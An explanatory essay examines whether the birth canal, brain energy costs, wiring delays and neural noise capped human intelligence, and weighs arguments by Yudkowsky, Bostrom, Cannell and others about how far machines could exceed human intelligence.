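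Some whales complicate the idea that cortical neuron counts might explain why humans outthink elephants. According to *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, the long-finned pilot whale has about 37.2 billion neurons in its neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex in mammals. That is almost twice the human number. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, found that the killer whale has more cortical neurons than any other mammal measured. But Scientific American's *Are Whales Smarter Than We Are?* gives the minke whale only 12.8 billion, two-thirds of the human figure. The counts also depend heavily on the method. For the false killer whale, two techniques gave results that differed about threefold.

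If the higher counts of whale neurons are right, neuron numbers alone do not determine intelligence. The arrangement of the cells matters too, and the whale neocortex lacks one of the six layers found in humans. Whales also help test how much the birth canal matters, because their calves do not have to pass through a complete ring of bone. Whales evolved far larger brains than ours but, as far as anyone can tell, do not reason better. However, their intelligence is hard to test, and an animal without hands or fire may have had less to gain from general cleverness.

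### The energy cost of a large brain

The adult human brain is about 2% of body weight but uses 20 to 25% of the body's resting energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* compares this share with about 8% in monkeys and apes and 3 to 4% in most mammals.

In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) used brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain consumes from birth to adulthood. Consumption peaked in childhood, when it equaled 66% of the body's resting energy use and 43% of the child's daily energy needs. Older estimates had put the brain's share of resting energy use highest at birth, at 87%, and at only 44% at age five.

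The brain has almost finished growing by around age four or five, when its demand for energy peaks. *Using the Gibbs Function as a Measure of Human Brain Development Trends* links the peak to the density of synapses, the connections between neurons, rather than to growth. Kuzawa and colleagues found that the body grew most slowly when the brain used the most glucose, and they inferred that human children grow slowly to leave enough energy for their brains. *A model for brain life history evolution* produced a similar pattern in a simulation, where body growth slowed in childhood because the brain was using the energy. The brain scans alone cannot prove that the brain's energy use slows body growth, but the simulation is consistent with that explanation.

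This makes childhood a more likely bottleneck than birth. If a brain twice as large used twice the energy, an adult would need roughly another 300 kilocalories a day, which is a small meal. A child at the peak of brain energy use would need 43% more food, or would have to grow even more slowly and start having children later. That could be a severe burden for hunter-gatherers, but much less of one where food is plentiful.

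### Delay, wiring and noise

Even if birth and food no longer limited brain size, a larger brain might not be much cleverer. *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 Scientific American article by Douglas Fox, describes the physical reasons. Signals have further to travel in a big brain, and take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, are faster when they are thicker, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40%.

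An axon without myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals, has to be four times as thick to carry signals twice as fast. If a brain doubled in length, width and height, its volume would increase eightfold. To keep delays the same, such an axon running across it would have to be twice as long and four times as thick, so it would take up 32 times the space. Real brains need less wiring than this because signals take somewhat longer to cross them, long axons are wrapped in myelin, and specialised areas have fewer long connections between them. Wiring still takes up a greater share of the space in larger brains.

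Primates partly avoid this because their neurons hardly get bigger as their brains do. When brain mass doubles, the number of neurons roughly doubles in primates but rises by only about 60% in rodents. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

Random errors may limit how much further neurons can shrink. Neurons fire by opening ion channels, tiny protein gates that let charged particles through, and heat sometimes makes a gate open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening has little effect. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in axons 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer gates would open by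 accident less often but use more energy.

One part of Fox's case has weakened since 2011. He cited studies from 2009 in which people with more direct connections between brain areas had higher IQs or better working memory. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* tested the idea in several data sets and found no significant link between intelligence and the overall efficiency of brain networks. *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* (Petrova, 2026) describes a newer study with a similar result, in which the connections of particular regions mattered but the efficiency of the whole brain did not. These results don't change the physics of delay and noise, but they suggest that shorter paths across the whole brain are not a simple route to higher intelligence.

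Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead. The various limits also differ in how general they are:

| What has the limit | Examples | How evolution has eased it |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies | Head size at birth, food for mother and child, years of dependence | Brain growth after birth, slow body growth, shared childcare |
| Neurons | Random opening of ion channels, slow signals, the thickness of fast axons | Small, densely packed neurons and myelin |
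| Any physical computer | Delay over distance, energy use and heat, space for connections, noise in small parts | Specialised areas with fewer long connections |

The general limits vary with the material. An axon's speed and the width at which it becomes too noisy depend on its membrane and proteins, and evolution has been limited to those parts for more than half a billion years.

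## Does the birth canal show that machines can far exceed human intelligence?

The ceiling argument is that biological limits stopped human intelligence where it is, and that machines can go beyond it because they do not share those limits. Machines do not have the limits of a body, and they have the limits of neurons only in a milder form. The birth canal is a vivid example of a biological limit, but the argument's best-known advocates give it only a small role.

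### Who cites the birth canal?

*Plenty of Room Above Us*, part of an e-book on machine intelligence, calls the human level of intelligence "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker created by evolution". It attributes that level to constraints such as slow neurons and "how large a skull can fit through a primate's birth canal", and concludes that machines will pass it on the way to the highest intelligence that physics allows.

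The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made a more careful argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He wrote that difficult births would explain why we see no "superintelligent mutants with triple-sized heads". A newborn's head with three times the usual volume would be about 13 centimetres across instead of 9. But he doubted that human heads are right at the limit set by birth. People with larger heads than average are born without killing their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than ours.

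In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom names skull volume and energy supply as the most obvious limits on the number of neurons an animal can have. He also mentions cooling, development time and signal delays, but not birth, in the passage, which is reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom relies more on comparing brains with computer hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor completes about two billion cycles. Signals in the fastest axons travel at 120 metres a second, so a brain can be at most 60 centimetres wide if a signal is to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. An electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet and still meet that time limit.

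On Bostrom's figures, signal delay would limit a brain to a sphere 60 centimetres wide, which has about 80 times the volume of a human brain, so delay alone would not have stopped human brains at their present size. But most axons carry signals far more slowly than the fastest ones, which lowers the limit.

Speed is also the main argument in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A machine that needed 1,000 sequential transistor operations to do the work of a single neural spike could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. It could also copy itself and trade experiences with the copies. Neither advantage depends on why the human brain is the size it is.

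### Four premises and two conclusions

Written out in full, the ceiling argument has four premises:

1. A biological limit stopped human brains from growing.
2. Without that limit, intelligence would have risen further.
3. Machines do not have that limit.
4. No other limit, one that brains and machines share, lies just above the human level.

If all four are true, the human level need not be the maximum. Many writers draw a stronger conclusion, that intelligence could go far beyond ours. For that, any shared limits would have to be far above the human level, and intelligence would have to keep rising most of the way to them. A plant that stopped growing at the greenhouse roof might have grown taller outdoors, but we can't tell from the roof how much taller. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, acknowledges that nobody knows how intelligent a mind can be. Bostrom is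 confident that machines can go much further because of their better hardware.

It makes little difference here whether the mother's pelvis or her metabolism limited the newborn's brain, because a machine has neither. A machine does need electricity, but its operator can buy more.

The birth canal matters most to the premise about shared limits. If the width of the pelvis, which has nothing to do with thinking, stopped human brains from growing, it would be a strange coincidence for the limit on all minds to lie just above the human level. Yudkowsky similarly argues that there is no known reason for intelligence to become abruptly harder to build just past that level. But if brains stopped growing because further intelligence had become hard to get, difficulty just above the human level would be no coincidence. The argument therefore depends heavily on the stopping point having been arbitrary.

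### A barrier or a balance of costs?

The evidence on childbirth makes it unlikely that the birth canal set a fixed limit on brain size. The canal can widen over many generations, and the brain does most of its growing after birth. It is more plausible that brains evolved to be larger until the extra deaths, food and years of childcare from a further increase offset its benefit.

How much room that leaves depends on the shape of the benefit. Suppose that a brain of size *s* brings a benefit, counted in surviving children, of *a* × ln(*s*), and that each unit of brain costs *c*. Selection then enlarges the brain until

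*s* = *a* / *c*

If the cost halves, the brain doubles in size. Now suppose the benefit levels off instead, following *a* × (1 − exp(−*s*)), where *s* is brain size and *a* is the maximum possible benefit. If *c*, the cost per unit of size, is 1% of *a*, the brain stops growing when it has 99% of the possible benefit. Halving the cost makes the brain 15% bigger and raises the benefit to 99.5% of the maximum. Costs stopped the growth in both cases, so we could not work out which case applies to humans from a fossil record that showed only the size at which brains stopped growing.

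Yudkowsky looks for the answer in how human brains grew to their present size. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking brought little extra benefit, selection should have favored a smaller brain that used less energy. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy during most of human evolution. He also finds no sign that each improvement took longer than the last. This is good evidence that extra thinking brought large benefits earlier on, but the most recent period matters more, and Yudkowsky allows that the extra benefit may have fallen by then. He thinks selection for bigger brains has probably been weak in very recent evolutionary history.

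He also points out that two different things could have fallen off. Bigger brains might have stopped adding much intelligence, or intelligence might have stopped adding many surviving children. The mathematician John von Neumann, by reputation one of the cleverest people who ever lived, had one child. The difference is crucial for machines:

| What stopped brains from growing? | Would lifting it have made humans cleverer? | Does it apply to machines? |
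|---|---|---|
| The birth canal | Yes, if bigger brains still added ability | No |
| Energy for mother or child | Yes, on the same condition | No, though computers have power bills |
| Cleverer people no longer had more surviving children | No, because selection would not have used the extra room | No |
| Bigger brains no longer added much ability | No | Possibly |

Only the last row gives a reason to doubt that machines can far exceed human intelligence. Even that problem might come from how brains are wired, and an engineer could wire a machine differently.

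*Why do people think intelligence will be easy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that greater intelligence would bring diminishing returns, because humans owe so much of their dominance to intelligence that evolution should have kept raising it until the gains became small. One reply to the post objects that the gains go to the whole group, so an individual can save the calories a smarter brain would need and still benefit from other people's intelligence. Selection may therefore stop well short of what would help everyone.

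The post also shows that the apparent size of an improvement depends on how it is measured. When accuracy rises from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, the errors halve each time, but the gains in percentage points shrink. When accuracy doubles from 6.25% to 12.5% to 25%, the gains grow. Small gains near 100% can still be valuable. A job with 100 steps, all of which must go right, succeeds 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 61% of the time if each is 99.5% reliable.

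### Did human intelligence stop at all?

Some writers reach the weak conclusion without appealing to any biological limit. Bostrom, quoted on organism.earth, says humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". The blog Technically Exists (2018) explains the idea through timing. Chimpanzee-like brains took about five million years to become human ones, while farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Once a species can build a civilisation, culture changes so much faster than genes that evolution has no time to add more intelligence, which leaves us near the minimum needed to start one.

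If this is right, a wider birth canal might not have made modern people any smarter. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten makes this point in response to the claim that we would be much smarter "if evolution had somehow managed to move the birth canal", arguing that we would only have reached our present stage sooner.

The timing argument is incomplete, however, because our species is at least 200,000 years old and spent more than nine-tenths of its history without farming. Brains had time to keep growing, and Yudkowsky interprets the fossils as showing little pressure on them to do so. Defenders can answer that wiring may have improved while size stayed the same, or that civilisation also had to wait for a suitable climate and enough people. Those answers are reasonable, but they make the description of humans as "the stupidest possible" a guess.

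In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), James Miles argues that human intelligence did stop evolving, but for a different reason. He thinks natural selection stopped acting on intelligence once culture had replaced kinship as the bond between large groups, so no evolved species anywhere could become much cleverer than we are. This goes too far, because culture can redirect selection as well as end it. For example, the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread after people began to keep cattle. But even if Miles is right, the limit he describes applies to minds that evolve, and his worry about AI is that it will lack compassion.

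### If it is an improvement, why has it not evolved?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask why, if a proposed human enhancement is an improvement, we have not already evolved that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and they accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed, so that a trait whose drawbacks once outweighed its benefits is now worthwhile. People may want things that did not help their ancestors survive or reproduce, and so were not selected for. Or engineers may have tools and materials that evolution lacked.

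Yudkowsky had arrived at a similar idea as a teenager, which he called Algernon's law after *Flowers for Algernon*, Daniel Keyes's story of a mouse and a man who become brilliant through surgery and then lose their intelligence. According to this law, if a simple genetic change would make people much more intelligent, it must have had some net disadvantage for our ancestors, or they would already have had it. The writer Gwern's *'Algernon's Law' directory* lists the study of childhood brain energy by Kuzawa and colleagues among its readings. The brain's very high energy use in childhood is the kind of disadvantage the law predicts.

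A trade-off that no longer applies can explain why evolution never produced a change that would be an improvement today. Bostrom and Sandberg use the birth canal as an example. A bigger head at birth could be fatal, but surgery has removed much of the danger, so a treatment that moderately increased brain growth in the womb could now be an improvement. Machines are not born, so this trade-off does not apply to them.

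The answer works only if the disadvantage that disappeared was the one that had kept evolution from making the change. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, illustrate this with drugs that reduce the need for sleep. If sleep only saved energy, such drugs would have almost no drawbacks where food is plentiful. But sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, so Bostrom and colleagues advise caution. Likewise, a bigger brain would need more energy throughout childhood, even if birth were no longer an obstacle.

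The cognitive gain from a larger brain may also be smaller than they assumed. They cite a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability, but Pietschnig and colleagues found 0.24.

Most of the challenge does not apply to people building machines, because they are not adjusting a finely tuned organ. One version still applies. Networks of neurons have been evolving for half a billion years, so if a much better way to learn exists, why has it not evolved?

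### Are brains already close to the best design?

Jake Cannell, an engineer who writes on LessWrong, thinks it has not turned up because it probably does not exist. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues against "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself from human level to vastly beyond it within days or hours. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computing is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell estimates that the brain performs perhaps 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, which is 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A millionfold improvement would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules, somewhat less than one electronvolt. He thinks this is too little for a reliable operation in any ordinary computer, which has to erase information as it works and gives off heat when it does.

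He therefore argues that the brain is close to a point where improving it in one respect makes it worse in another. He says much the same of its software, noting that evolution found similar solutions in several distant lineages and that AI researchers later found them again. He does not claim that the brain is perfectly optimised for intelligence, and he regards a very fast takeoff as unlikely but not impossible.

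The obvious reply is that the brain is efficient within the constraints of being made of cells, fitting in a skull and running on a few meals a day. A machine no more efficient per operation could perform a thousand times as many operations as the brain by drawing 10 kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles. That need not make it a thousand times as intelligent, but Cannell's calculation does not show that intelligence is limited to the human level.

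One of Cannell's own examples supports the reply. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed the best human players of Go. Cannell stresses that it learned no more from each game than a person would, and that it won by playing far more games than fit into a lifetime. That weakens the case for a sudden leap in efficiency, but it also shows that a machine can surpass people through more practice than any person could get.

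Another objection is that human brains may already be too big for the experience they get. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study of language models found that model size and training data should grow together to make the best use of available computing. If brains follow a similar rule, extra neurons might have been largely wasted on an animal that learns for only a few decades, which could also help explain why whales and elephants are not smarter than we are. But nobody knows how to convert neurons into model parameters, or a childhood into a quantity of text. The rule also describes the most efficient use of computing, and a network larger than the ideal can still improve as it grows. Even if the objection is sound, the limit it identifies is the length of a life, which copies of a program could get around by pooling what they learn.

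Cannell also expects today's AI to reproduce human minds, biases included, because it learns from human writing. In his words, "humans in produces humans out". A system that could only imitate would stall at about the level of the people it learned from, which would bring a shared limit much closer.

### What AI systems have already done

Mathematics provides a direct test. In 2023, Google DeepMind applied its FunSearch system to the problem of finding the largest cap set, a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, where no three of the points lie on a line. FunSearch uses a language model to write short programs and automatically checks what they produce. In eight dimensions, the largest cap set that mathematicians had built contained 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

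This result is much better evidence for the weak conclusion than any evidence from the pelvis. Nobody had written the answer down, so training on human work does not limit a system to what humans have already done. The best human result was not a limit for machines, at least on this problem.

FunSearch's success is weaker evidence of how far intelligence can exceed ours. It generated a huge number of programs and kept building on the best, so speed and persistence account for much of its advantage. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a proof, which gives an AI system a clear signal to learn from. There is no such test for a company's plan or a peace treaty.

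The idea of a single "human level" is also too simple. *Plenty of Room Above Us* points out that machines have long been far better than people at arithmetic. Yet in 2024, leading chatbots that could write working computer programs often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Such models process text in chunks, usually of several letters, which makes single letters hard to count.

The premise that humans and machines share no limit just above human level therefore needs to be tested separately for each ability. Machines have surpassed people at arithmetic, Go and particular mathematical problems, while capable models have made mistakes on tasks that a child can do. These mistakes don't indicate a universal limit, because human brains already do better at those tasks.
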